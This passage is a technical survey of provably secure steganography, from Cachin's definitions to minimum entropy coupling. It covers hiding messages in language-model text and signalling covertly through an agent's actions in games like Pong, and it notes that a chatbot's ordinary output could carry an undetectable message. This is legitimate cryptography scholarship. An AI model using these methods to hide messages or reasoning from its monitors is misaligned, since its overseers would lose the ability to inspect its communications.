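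The pair scheme of Ryabko and Ryabko avoids this problem because it never changes how often each letter occurs. It hides a bit in the order of two different letters, which on the A/B source gives 0.24 bits per letter. Longer blocks give a higher rate. A block with three As and two Bs, for example, has ten possible arrangements, all equally probable whatever the source's frequencies are. Alice numbers them from 0 to 9. If the innocent block is among the first eight, she uses three hidden bits to choose which of the eight to send, and if it is one of the last two, she uses one hidden bit to choose between them. Such a block carries 2.6 bits on average. Over all blocks of five letters the rate is 0.41 bits per letter, and it approaches the full entropy of 0.971 as the blocks get longer.

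The same idea works for sources with memory if Alice knows a limit on how far back the memory goes. If each letter depends on the one before, two blocks have the same probability when they contain the same pairs of neighbouring letters equally often and begin and end with the same letters. AABAB and ABAAB meet this condition, since each contains AA once, BA once and AB twice. The other eight arrangements of these letters do not, so the block now carries one hidden bit instead of 2.6. The rate still approaches the entropy of the source as blocks get longer, and the stegotext has exactly the covertext distribution.

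Ryabko and Ryabko also prove that some sources allow no such shortcut. Their example is a source that picks a block of n bits uniformly from a list of half of all possible blocks, where the list has no description much shorter than itself. A perfectly secure system can send only blocks on the list. If its program hides bits at a fixed positive rate per letter, someone with the program and part of the list could reconstruct the rest by running the program repeatedly. The program must therefore contain a large part of the list, so its length grows exponentially with n. Ryabko and Ryabko suspect that natural language and photographs present a similar difficulty.

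Wang and Moulin ask how much Alice can hide if she does know the distribution. In their model, somebody else supplies the covertext and Alice may change it only within a limit on distortion. This describes a company that marks confidential documents to trace leaks, since it cannot rewrite the documents freely. Let X be the stegotext letter that Alice sends in place of the covertext letter C. Against a passive observer, the capacity is the largest value of

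H(X|C)

for which X has the same distribution as C and the distortion stays within the limit. If there is no limit, the capacity is H(C), the whole entropy of the covertext.

For fair random bits, the capacity is the entropy of a choice with probabilities a and 1 − a, where a is the fraction of bits that Alice may change. If she may change 11 per cent of them, she can hide half a bit per bit of covertext. If an active observer then flips one bit in a hundred at random, the capacity falls to about 0.42. Requiring perfect security does not reduce the capacity in this example, since watermarking without any secrecy has the same capacity.

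Wang and Moulin achieve perfect security in general by starting from a code that preserves only the number of times each letter occurs. Alice and Bob then use their key to shuffle the positions, which makes every arrangement of the same letters equally likely. For n letters, the key must specify one of n! permutations, which takes about 8,500 bits when n is 1,000. If the letters are only As and Bs, that is many times longer than the hidden message.

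### Whether a true distribution is available

These constructions assume that innocent messages follow a distribution of known form, and Cachin conceded that this is their weak point. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) states that nobody knows the model for digital media perfectly, so every practical scheme is imperfect. Ker asks how anyone could establish that a real system is perfect. Mathematical covertexts have a distribution by definition, but photographs do not, because they record things in the world.

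Not knowing the distribution also hampers the observer. Katzenbeisser and Petitcolas point out that a general model of greyscale pictures may not be enough, because she needs to know which pictures these two people usually send each other. If the errors in her model are larger than Alice's changes, the model cannot help her detect them. But she can manage with a worse model than Alice, because she needs to find only one feature that differs from innocent messages, while Alice must match them all to be perfectly secure. Filler notes that the square-root law applies to Alice as soon as the observer has any detector that works better than chance.

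It is easy to overlook that a letter's probability can depend on the letters before it. If B never follows B in a source, and Alice draws each letter with the right overall frequency but ignores the previous letter, she will soon send BB and reveal herself. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich, in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, attribute many failures of real systems to false assumptions about the ability to sample covertexts, and show that too little knowledge of past states can be catastrophic.

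### Observers with limited computing power

Cachin's observer has unlimited computing power, which no real observer has. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) therefore require only that no efficient observer can detect a hidden message. In their model, a channel gives the probabilities of the next document for every possible history of the exchange. Alice may not know these probabilities, but she can sample from them. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of photographs of a city, which Alice may be able to take even though nobody can write a program that produces them from random bits.

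The observer may choose the message that Alice is to hide. She then receives either stegotexts that contain it or ordinary documents from the channel, and guesses which. Her advantage is the difference between the probabilities that she accuses an active and an inactive Alice:

|(1 − β) − α|.

The system is secure if every polynomial-time observer has a negligible advantage, meaning that the advantage shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the key gets longer.

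Cachin's definition also limits any observer's advantage against an ε-secure system to √(ε ln 2 / 2), by Pinsker's inequality. For one letter of the A/B source with ε = 0.029, this limit is 0.100, and the test that accuses Alice whenever the letter is B achieves 0.1.

The converse fails, as an example from Katzenbeisser and Petitcolas shows. It uses RSA, a cipher that an observer can break if she can factor very large numbers. The covertexts encrypt strings that end in 0, and the stegotexts encrypt strings that end in 1. No message can be both, so Cachin's relative entropy is infinite, and an observer with unlimited computing power detects every stegotext. But guessing the last bit of an RSA plaintext better than chance is as hard as breaking RSA, so an efficient observer has no useful advantage if RSA is secure.

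Katzenbeisser and Petitcolas offer this example in support of their own definition, which also involves a game. The observer may request as many innocent covertexts as her computing time allows. She may also submit her own covertexts and messages and see the resulting stegotexts. For instance, she can submit a picture in a single colour to find out where the system makes its changes. A judge then tosses a coin and gives her either a fresh covertext or a stegotext, and she must guess which it is. The covertexts come from an arbitrary fixed sequence, so the definition does not refer to a true distribution. In its strictest form, it requires security for every such sequence. Katzenbeisser and Petitcolas left open the problem of constructing provably secure systems.

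If the observer's computing power is limited, Alice and Bob do not need a key as long as the message, because they can stretch a short key into a long string that an efficient observer cannot tell from random bits. They do not even need to meet beforehand. *Public Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) constructs systems in which Alice needs only a key that Bob has published. This is impossible against an unlimited observer, for the same reason that perfect security is impossible without a key. Alice uses nothing that only Bob knows, so his private key gives him no advantage over such an observer in recovering the message.

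In return, security now depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and nobody has proved that they exist. Hopper and colleagues showed in 2002 that one-way functions are sufficient for secure steganography, and the 2009 journal version shows that both one-way functions and the ability to sample from the channel are necessary. The guarantee may also expire, because an observer who keeps Alice's letters can test them again when she has better algorithms. Better algorithms would not help her detect a perfectly secure stegotext.

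### The cost of sampling

The basic construction is called rejection sampling. Alice and Bob share the key to a pseudorandom function, which assigns w apparently random bits to every possible document. Alice draws documents from the channel until she finds one whose bits match the next w bits of her encrypted message, then sends that document. Bob applies the function to it to recover the bits. Since about one document in 2^w matches, Alice needs about 2^w draws.

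Alice can fail if the channel offers too little variety. This variety is measured by the min-entropy h, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely document. Dedić and colleagues describe a system that fails with probability about 2^(w−h) per document. With h = 30 and w = 10, this is about one in a million, and Alice needs about 1,024 draws per document.

In this system, Alice and Bob also count the documents and include the count in the function's input, so the same document stands for different bits each time. Without the count, an observer can look for patterns among documents that carry the same hidden bits, and the bound on her advantage is about l² · 2^(2w−h) for l documents, which is already 0.1 for ten documents in this example. The 2002 conference paper by Hopper and colleagues contained a construction of this kind, but its security proof was faulty. The full version replaced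 this construction with one that hides a single bit per document and gets each bit wrong at least a quarter of the time, so it needs heavy error correction. Dedić and colleagues later gave a new proof for the original idea.

Dedić and colleagues also prove that no system can do much better if Alice knows nothing about the channel except its min-entropy and can only sample from it. To hide w bits in one document, such a system must draw at least c · 2^w documents, where c approaches 1/(2e), or about 0.18, as security and reliability approach perfection. Alice needs this many because she has to choose among the documents she has drawn, and each has only about one chance in 2^w of carrying the right bits. Inventing a document would not be safe, since the channel might never produce it.

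Hiding 20 bits in a single document therefore takes at least about 190,000 draws, and rejection sampling takes about a million. Spreading the bits over 20 documents takes only about 40 draws, but Alice then needs a plausible reason to send 20 documents. Dedić and colleagues conclude that any large improvement must come from knowing more about the channel, as Alice does when her covertext comes from a language model that computes the probability of every next word.

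## Perfect security as a coupling problem

A language model computes the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. It generates text by repeatedly drawing a token at random according to these probabilities and adding it to the end. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so anyone who has the model can calculate it.

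Cachin's definition assumes that everybody knows the covertext distribution, but nobody knows it for letters that people write. If Alice's innocent messages are samples from a language model, the model defines the distribution and this problem disappears. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) credit deep generative models, which also produce speech and images, with making long-sought provable security feasible. To hide a message, Alice must choose tokens so that her text depends on the message but has exactly the same distribution as ordinary samples from the model. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2023) describes the form that every solution to this problem takes.

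### The two theorems

Alice first encrypts her message with the shared key, so that the encrypted message X is uniformly random whatever she wants to say. She then follows an encoding rule, which may use private coin tosses and gives the probability P(s|x) of sending the stegotext s when X = x.

A coupling of X and the covertext C is a joint distribution γ(x,s) with marginals P_X and P_C. If we write γ as a table with a row for each encrypted message and a column for each possible text, the row sums give P_X and the column sums give P_C. By the first theorem, an encoding rule is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from such a coupling.

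To prove the theorem, let γ(x,s) = P_X(x) · P(s|x). Each row sums to P_X(x), and each column sums to P_S(s), the total probability that Alice sends s. So γ is a coupling of P_X and P_C exactly when P_S = P_C, which is the definition of perfect security. The theorem mostly restates that definition, but it expresses security as a constraint on a table, so Alice can look for the most informative table that satisfies it.

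The A/B source emits A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. To send a single encrypted bit, Alice always sends A if the bit is 0. If it is 1, she sends A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bit 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The columns add up to 0.6 and 0.4, so no observer can detect her. If Bob receives a B, he knows that the bit is 1. If he receives an A, the bit is 0 with probability 0.5/0.6, or 83 per cent, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. On average he learns

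1 − 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.61 bits.

Other tables are also perfectly secure. Alice could ignore the bit and send A with probability 0.6 in either case, which fills the table with 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 and tells Bob nothing. The second theorem identifies the best choice: a perfectly secure rule carries the most information if and only if its coupling has the least possible joint entropy. The proof uses the identity

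I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X,S).

The encryption fixes H(X), and perfect security fixes H(S) at H(C). Only the joint entropy H(X,S) can vary, so minimizing it maximizes the mutual information between X and S.

For one bit and the A/B source, the probability t of the combination "0 and A" determines the whole table and can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Joint entropy is a concave function of t, so its minimum lies at an end of this range. Both ends give 1.361 bits, so the table above is optimal. The middle, t = 0.3, gives the useless table, with 1.971 bits. *On the Entropy of Couplings* (Kovačević, Stanojević and Šenk, 2013) shows that, in general, independence gives the maximum joint entropy and every minimum lies at a corner of the set of couplings.

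Cachin's partition scheme sends one bit per letter of this source, but after 100 letters an observer who never raises a false alarm may detect most stegotexts. The coupling needs at least 164 letters to send 100 bits, plus some for error correction, but the observer learns nothing from them about whether a message is hidden.

### The capacity limit

Alice can do better than 0.61 bits per letter by coupling the letter with several encrypted bits at once. With two bits, there are four equally likely encrypted messages. She sends A for two of them, B for one, and A with probability 0.4 for the fourth. Only the fourth requires a random choice, and Bob learns 0.73 bits from the letter. With four encrypted bits he learns 0.91, and with ten he learns 0.970. In the ten-bit case, one letter reduces his uncertainty about which of 1,024 messages Alice is sending from ten bits to about nine, and later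 letters can remove the rest.

These figures approach 0.971 bits, the entropy of the source, and no perfectly secure scheme can exceed it. Let M be the hidden message and K everything that Alice and Bob share. What Bob learns from the stegotext is

I(M;S|K) = H(S|K) − H(S|M,K) ≤ H(S|K) ≤ H(S) = H(C).

The first inequality holds because entropy is never negative, the second holds because knowing the key cannot increase the average uncertainty about S, and the final equality follows from perfect security. The formula has to include the key because, without the key, the stegotext gives no information about M.

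The limit depends heavily on the model and the task, because a model that is nearly certain of its next word leaves Alice little choice. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, Yan and Murawaki (2026) found that the 2019 model GPT-2 had an entropy of about 5.9 bits per token when continuing web pages, so a 128-bit message needs about 22 tokens on average. In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, Pang and Bai (2026) had models with about 7 billion parameters respond to users' instructions, and measured 0.82 bits per token for Mistral and 1.56 for Qwen2. At Mistral's rate, the same message takes at least 156 tokens.

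### Why the best coupling is hard to find

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.19 to four words, and Alice wants to hide one fair bit. She can put 0.31 and 0.19 in one group and 0.27 and 0.23 in the other. Each group has a probability of exactly 0.5, so she can hide the bit with perfect security by using it to choose the group. This is a minimum entropy coupling, because every word determines the bit.

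With thousands of words, finding such a division is the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. This problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. An algorithm for minimum entropy couplings would solve the partition problem, because it would find a coupling in which every word determines the bit whenever one exists. Kovačević and colleagues use a similar argument, based on the more general subset sum problem, to prove that minimum entropy coupling is NP-hard.

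Good approximations are much easier to compute. A 2017 greedy algorithm by Murat Kocaoglu and colleagues pairs the largest remaining probability in one distribution with the largest in the other, assigns the pair the smaller of the two values, subtracts that value from both, and repeats. On the A/B source, it assigns 0.5 to A and bit 0, then 0.4 to B and bit 1, then the remaining 0.1 to A and bit 1. This reproduces the optimal table.

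In general the result may be slightly worse than the optimum. *Minimum-Entropy Couplings and their Applications* (2019) gives a different algorithm, which produces a coupling whose joint entropy exceeds the minimum by at most 1 bit. *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (2023) proves that the greedy algorithm is always within about 0.53 bits of the minimum. Compton's *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can come within any fixed ε of the minimum. The degree of the polynomial grows faster than 1/ε² as ε shrinks, so this settles a theoretical question but does not give a practical method.

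A guarantee of losing at most half a bit means little when a token has only 0.82 bits of entropy. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* lists this loss and the computation required as main weaknesses of coupling-based steganography. The loss affects only capacity. Each of these algorithms produces an exact coupling with slightly more entropy than necessary, so the columns of the table still add up to P_C and security remains perfect.

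### Coupling one token at a time

Even the approximations are impractical for whole texts, because the table would need a column for every possible text. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore use a method called iMEC, which couples the encrypted message with one token at a time and keeps track of what Bob has learned.

Return to the single bit on the A/B source, and suppose that Alice's first letter was A. Bob now believes that the bit is 0 with probability 0.833 and 1 with probability 0.167. Alice can calculate his belief, since it depends only on the rule and the letter she sent. For the second letter, she couples these probabilities, instead of a fair bit, with the source:

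| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 0.600 | 0.233 | 0.833 |
| Bit 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Total | 0.600 | 0.400 | 1 |

If the bit is 1, she must send B. If it is 0, she sends A with probability 0.6/0.833 = 0.72. If Bob then sees a second A, he knows the bit is 0. If he sees a B, he is nearly undecided, with a 58 per cent chance that the bit is 0 and a 42 per cent chance that it is 1. On average, his uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.39 bits after the first letter and to 0.235 bits after the second.

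For a longer message, iMEC divides the encrypted bits into blocks of, say, ten or twenty bits. At each step it picks the block Bob is most uncertain about, couples his current belief about that block with the model's probabilities for the next token, and draws a token from the coupling's row for the block's true value. Bob repeats the same calculations with the tokens he receives and gets a probability for every possible value of each block.

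The whole text has exactly the model's distribution because each token does, given the tokens before it. Bob's belief is the correct distribution of the encrypted block given the text so far, and the columns of each table add up to the model's probabilities for the next token. Someone who does not know the encrypted message therefore sees each token with the probability the model gives it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the model's probability for the complete text. Unlike the systems of Ryabko and Ryabko, this method does not require the letters to be independent or to have limited memory, but Alice and Bob must be able to compute the distribution.

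### The original experiments

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested iMEC on uniform noise over 40 symbols and on three generative models: GPT-2 for text, WaveRNN for speech and Image Transformer for small colour images. They compared it with three earlier methods. Arithmetic coding treats the encrypted message as a number, gives each token a share of an interval in proportion to its probability, and sends the token whose share contains the number. Meteor does something similar but masks the message with fresh pseudorandom bits for every token. Adaptive dynamic grouping, or ADG, sorts the tokens into groups of roughly equal probability and uses the message to choose a group.

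Each run hid 80 random bits. For iMEC, the measured relative entropy between stegotext and covertext never exceeded the computer's rounding error. For arithmetic coding and ADG, it was many orders of magnitude larger. Meteor did fairly well on uniform noise and worse on the generative models. The measurements used D(P_S‖P_C), the reverse of Cachin's order.

With 20-bit blocks, iMEC also hid more bits per unit of covertext entropy than any other method on text, speech and pictures, although ADG did best on uniform noise. Larger blocks raised capacity but took longer. Coupling took about a tenth as long as the model took to compute its probabilities with 10-bit blocks, and about ten times as long with 20-bit blocks. Arithmetic coding and Meteor got stuck in roughly 3 per cent of runs. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues discarded these runs, which if anything made the two methods look better than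 they were.

The paper states that 30 seconds of synthetic speech could hide 225 kilobytes, but this is inconsistent with its other figures. At 24,000 samples per second, 30 seconds contain 720,000 samples, and the paper gives WaveRNN's entropy as 0.35 bits per sample. The capacity limit is therefore 252,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes. The paper presumably means 225 kilobits, which would be 89 per cent of the limit.

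iMEC's advantage in capacity has not held up in later comparisons. Yan and Murawaki hid 128-bit messages in GPT-2's output, sampling from its full vocabulary, and found that iMEC used 71 per cent of the available entropy while arithmetic coding used nearly all of it. The original experiments restricted the vocabulary, so both results can be correct. Arithmetic coding, however, had a relative entropy of about 0.002 bits per token, which adds up to nearly 2 bits over 1,000 tokens. Under Cachin's bound, an observer who raises no false alarms could then detect as many as three quarters of stegotexts.

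### Using the entropy that iMEC wastes

A coupling wastes capacity when a token has more entropy than the block it encodes. Suppose the next token has probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and Bob is uncertain about a single fair bit. The best coupling uses either of the first two tokens for a 0 and the third for a 1. The token has 1.5 bits of entropy but conveys only 1, because the choice between the first two tokens is random. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* recovers the other half bit with a technique called merging. Merging treats the first two tokens as one group and, whenever that group comes up, couples the choice within it with another part of the message. This happens half the time and conveys one more bit, which brings the average to 1.5.

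The same work extends the iterative method to messages that are not uniformly random. Its algorithm, ARIMEC, treats the message as a path through a tree, which it follows from the root, and backs up when an earlier branch starts to look unlikely. Alice can then skip encryption and use a second language model to predict her message. In the experiment, GPT-2 wrote both the secret messages and the innocent ones from different prompts, and ARIMEC hid substantially more information than a method that treated all secret messages as equally likely. As with the keyless compression that Anderson and Petitcolas imagined, this is perfectly secure only if Alice's messages follow the predicted probabilities.

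Most later schemes use the shared key to choose the token as well as to encrypt the message. Discop, which Jinyang Ding and colleagues published in 2023, is an example. Ordinary sampling from the A/B source can use a uniform random number r between 0 and 1, giving A if r is below 0.6 and B otherwise. In this scheme, Alice and Bob both derive r from their key. Alice uses r to hide a 0 and r + 0.5 to hide a 1, subtracting 1 if the sum reaches 1. The shifted number is also uniform, so the letters keep their distribution. Bob knows r, so he can work out which letter each bit would have produced. The two letters differ 80 per cent of the time, and Bob can then read the bit with certainty. When the letters are the same, Alice tries the same bit again with the next letter.

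This conveys 0.8 bits per letter, more than the 0.61 of the minimum entropy coupling. The second theorem still holds, but it covers only encoding rules that use the key just for encryption. The advantage disappears with long blocks, since a coupling with ten encrypted bits comes within a thousandth of a bit of the limit.

Discop is inefficient when one token dominates. If a token has a probability of 0.9, then r and r + 0.5 lead to different tokens only 20 per cent of the time, so Alice hides an average of 0.2 bits where the entropy is at least 0.47 bits. Sorting the tokens into a binary tree and hiding bits at each branch recovers most of the lost capacity, but takes longer. Like Discop, Wang and colleagues' SparSamp adds a number that depends on the message to a pseudorandom one, but it uses several tokens to narrow the possible messages down to one.

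Yan and Murawaki start from range coding, a relative of arithmetic coding. They treat a message of l bits as a whole number below 2^l and divide the range of possible numbers among the tokens. After Alice sends a token, they repeat the process within that token's share. A token with a probability of 1/8 shrinks the range to an eighth and so conveys three bits. This distorts the distribution slightly because the shares must be whole numbers. A 16-bit message has 65,536 possible values, for example, and a token with a probability of 0.65 receives 42,599 of them instead of exactly 42,598.4. The distortion gets worse as the range shrinks. Before each token, Alice therefore rotates her number within the current range by a random amount derived from the key, which makes every position in the range equally likely. Bob reverses the rotations at the end.

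The table gives Yan and Murawaki's results for GPT-2. The zeros for relative entropy follow from proofs.

| Method | Relative entropy (bits per token) | Entropy used | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 0.00195 | 99.8% | 1,025 |
| ADG | 0.00016 | 81.6% | 36 |
| Meteor, unsorted | 0.042 | 72.0% | 950 |
| iMEC | 0 | 71.4% | 27 |
| Discop, unsorted | 0 | 39.3% | 218 |
| Discop, sorted | 0 | 95.2% | 44 |
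| SparSamp | 0 | 96.8% | 1,268 |
| Range coding with rotation | 0 | 99.98% | 1,555 |

Pang and Bai reach similar capacity by another method and prove a lower bound on it. Alice and Bob keep a list of about a million candidates for the beginning of the message. For each token, they use the key to draw a separate sample from the model for every candidate, and Alice sends the sample drawn for the true one. Any single sample has the model's distribution, so the text does too. Bob removes every candidate whose sample was a different token. A token with a probability of 1/4 removes about three quarters of the list and so conveys two bits. The remaining candidates are then extended with further bits to refill the list. A 20-bit check at the end identifies the right message, with a chance of failure of about one in a million. This scheme used 98 per cent of the entropy on Mistral and 99 per cent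 on Qwen2, compared with 87 and 91 per cent for SparSamp.

### Keys, tokens and rounding errors

These newer schemes are perfectly secure only if Alice and Bob share a truly random key long enough to supply fresh numbers for every token. In practice, the schemes stretch a short key, so they are secure only against an observer with limited computing power. The same applies to iMEC if the key that encrypts the message is shorter than the message.

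Bob also needs the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, since he has to recompute every probability. Small differences can ruin the decoding. *STEALTH* (2026) points out that the two sides' calculations must agree bit for bit, which is difficult on different hardware and harder if one side runs the model at lower numerical precision. Its own scheme does not require exact agreement and corrects the resulting errors with redundant bits. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* describes a scheme that needs only access to a model that accepts a seed for its random numbers, not the probabilities.

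Alice chooses tokens but Bob receives text, which his software may split into different tokens. If she sends " week" and then "end", Bob may read the single token " weekend". From then on, his probabilities differ from hers and he loses the message. *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Jiang, 2026) tested a coder that ignores this problem. The coder failed to decode 23 of 600 English texts, 67 of 600 Chinese texts and 72 of 600 Japanese texts.

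Jiang proves that avoiding such errors altogether leaves less entropy for the message. If Alice could send either " week" or " weekend" under the same key, Bob could not be sure which one a text beginning with " weekend" came from. The key must therefore determine in advance whether a token may end at " week", and the message cannot use that choice. In one example, these choices account for 0.36 of the 3.48 bits available for the next token. On average they take 7 to 9 per cent of the entropy in English, Chinese and Japanese, even though Bob's software would misread at most 8 tokens in 1,000. The loss is this large because Alice has to decide before she knows whether the rest of the text will be ambiguous.

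The theorem applies to schemes that never make an error, match every model exactly and run the model only on the tokens Alice has sent. Jiang's own scheme reaches the limit. It used 91 per cent of the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B in English and decoded every text in the main comparison. Another scheme used 98 per cent by also running the model on alternative ways of splitting the text into tokens, which took more than four model runs per token.

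Rounding can undermine perfect security. If a coder rounds probabilities coarsely, some very unlikely tokens can never appear in its stegotext. Jiang cites work by Wenzhao Cao and colleagues (2026), who detected arithmetic coding and Meteor by the absence of such tokens. With finer rounding, the excluded tokens in Jiang's scheme have a total probability below 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at each step. Cachin's relative entropy is still infinite, because covertext can contain these tokens and stegotext cannot. But ordinary sampling produces one of them less than once in eight billion steps on average, so an observer would take a very long time to notice their absence.

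All of this assumes a passive observer. If an active observer replaces one word early in the text, Bob's probabilities are wrong for every token that follows. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call this a main limitation of their work and suggest error correction as a remedy.

### Whose distribution the stegotext matches

Perfect security here means that the stegotext matches the model's distribution, which may be quite different from what Alice would write herself. Yan and Murawaki separate the two with the triangle inequality. Let d be the total variation distance, which equals the largest advantage that any observer can have in telling two distributions apart. Then

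d(normal messages, stegotext) ≤ d(normal messages, model) + d(model, stegotext).

A perfectly secure scheme makes the last term zero but leaves the one before it unchanged. A warden who expects letters in Alice's own style and can recognise a language model's prose will catch her whichever coupling she uses.

Most tests of these schemes measure only the last term. Yan and Murawaki asked three people to pick out stegotexts mixed with ordinary output of the same model, and the three were right 47 to 51 per cent of the time. The proofs predict this result, but it does not show that the texts would pass for human writing. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that normal content changes over time and with circumstances, which makes it hard both for Alice to imitate and for the observer to model.

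There is no gap when everyone expects the messages to come from the model. If Alice is a chatbot, its ordinary output is the covertext, and even an observer who knows the model, the prompt and the settings has no advantage in detecting a hidden message.

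## Signalling through actions

Alice can inform Bob without writing anything if he can see what she does. Suppose they both guess each toss of a fair coin and win a point only when both are right. Alice knows all the tosses in advance and Bob knows nothing, as in one of the games in *Online Matching Coins*. If Alice always guesses correctly, Bob is right half the time, so they win half the tosses. They do better if Alice uses her guess on each odd-numbered toss to tell Bob the result of the next. They then win a quarter of the odd-numbered tosses and all the even-numbered ones, or 62.5 per cent overall.

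*Online Matching Pennies* (Gossner, Hernández and Neyman, 2003) works out how much a "prophet" like Alice can tell a "follower" in this way. Control engineers call the same problem implicit communication. *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control* (2010) explains that a controller's actions must then both steer a system and send messages through it.

### Markov coding games

Sokota and colleagues gave the problem a general form, which they call a Markov coding game. The sender receives a random message m, whose distribution both players know. She then acts in a Markov decision process that has nothing to do with the message. The receiver sees the whole trajectory, meaning every state and action, and makes a guess m̂. Both players want to maximise

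E[R + ζ · 1(m̂ = m)],

where R is the sender's total reward, 1(m̂ = m) is 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise, and ζ is the value of a right guess.

In a simplified version of their example, the message is a fair bit and Alice makes a single choice between action A, which gives a reward of 4, and action B, which gives a reward of 3. If she always chooses A, Bob has to guess the bit at random, and the expected total is 4 + ζ/2. If she chooses A for a 0 and B for a 1, the expected total is 3.5 + ζ. Signalling is therefore worthwhile when ζ is greater than 1.

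Two agents that learn by trial and error may never discover how to signal through their actions. If Alice first learns that A earns a higher reward and always chooses it, Bob has no reason to watch her choice. While he ignores it, she has no reason to signal. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Standard learning methods also evaluate an action by its consequences, but its value as a signal depends on what Alice would have done with a different message. Bob can infer from B that the bit is 1 only if she would have chosen A for a 0.

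### Paying for randomness first

Sokota and colleagues avoid this difficulty by dealing with reward and communication separately. In the first step, Alice ignores the message and learns a policy that maximises

E[Σ (R(s,a) + α H(A|s))],

where the sum runs over the steps of the game and H(A|s) is the entropy of her choice in state s. The number α, called the temperature, sets how much reward she will give up for a bit of entropy. The resulting policy is most random where the actions are almost equally good, since randomness costs little there.

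For a single choice, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(R/α). With α = 1.71, Alice chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, the same probabilities as the A/B source. At a lower temperature α she chooses A more often, and at a higher one both probabilities approach 0.5.

In the second step, she couples the message with these random choices. The best coupling for a fair bit is the one from the previous section. She always chooses A for a 0, and for a 1 she chooses A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. Bob knows the policy and can work out the same coupling, so he guesses 0 if he sees A and 1 if he sees B, and he is right 90 per cent of the time.

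Alice earns 4 when the bit is 0 and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.2 when it is 1, an average of 3.6. When she follows the policy without sending a message, she earns 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3, which is also 3.6.

The same is true of longer games. In every state, Alice couples Bob's current belief about the message with the policy's action probabilities, just as iMEC does with a language model's token probabilities. Averaged over the messages, she therefore chooses each action as often as she would without a message. The environment responds only to her action, so every trajectory has the same probability as it would if she sent nothing, and the expected reward does not change.

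Alice does not control how the environment responds, so she cannot couple the message with a whole trajectory in advance and has to proceed one action at a time. Making each action as informative as possible does not guarantee the best result over the whole game.

### Pictures sent through Pong

Sokota and colleagues first tested the method on a 4 × 4 grid, where the sender earns 1 point for reaching the opposite corner within eight moves. The baseline paired a sender trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with a receiver that always made the best possible guess. Both methods did well with 8 and 32 messages. With 128 messages, the baseline's receiver was right only slightly more than half the time, while the coupling method remained optimal or nearly so. The grid has only 20 shortest routes, so a sender with 128 messages must also use longer ones.

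The next experiments used two larger games, Cartpole and Pong. In Cartpole, the player balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The message was a random black-and-white picture of 16 × 16 pixels (256 bits) in Cartpole and 22 × 22 pixels (484 bits) in Pong. Each game offered only two actions, neither redundant, so a move could carry at most one bit. At suitable temperatures, the sender transmitted the pictures without error and still achieved the highest possible expected score.

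When the environment replaced 5 per cent of the sender's actions with random ones, the Cartpole player kept its score but the picture had a few wrong pixels. In Pong, the same noise left the picture intact, but the player won only about 80 per cent of games. With 50 per cent of actions replaced, both the play and the picture were poor.

*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* repeated the Cartpole and Pong experiments with messages written by GPT-2. The policies scored perfectly in all 100 games, and a coupling that used GPT-2's probabilities needed substantially fewer moves than one that treated all messages as equally likely.

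### The trade-off between rate and reward

An onlooker may see the results of actions but not the actions themselves. Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, study a receiver who sees only the sequence of states. If the environment is random, the receiver cannot always tell which action the sender took, so the message needs error correction. Wu and colleagues prove that the highest reliable rate, in bits per step, is

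C(V) = max I(A; S⁺ | S),

where S is the current state, A the action and S⁺ the next state. The maximum is over all policies with an average reward of at least V. It can be computed efficiently, because it is the solution of a convex optimisation problem.

One example is a wheel with three regions that pay 5, −5 and 0. The player spins it clockwise or anticlockwise. The pointer moves to the next region in that direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put, in which case the receiver learns nothing about the player's choice. The highest-earning policy alternates between the regions that pay 5 and 0 and earns 2.5 per spin on average, but its choices are fixed, so they carry no information. A player who chooses directions at random sends 0.8 bits per spin, the most possible, but earns nothing on average.

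Suppose the player goes the wrong way one time in ten in the two better regions and chooses at random in the bad one. The average reward falls to 1.82 and the rate rises to 0.41 bits, so the player gets about half the maximum rate by giving up just over a quarter of the reward. The first bits reduce the reward least because a rare choice adds a lot of entropy relative to how often it occurs.

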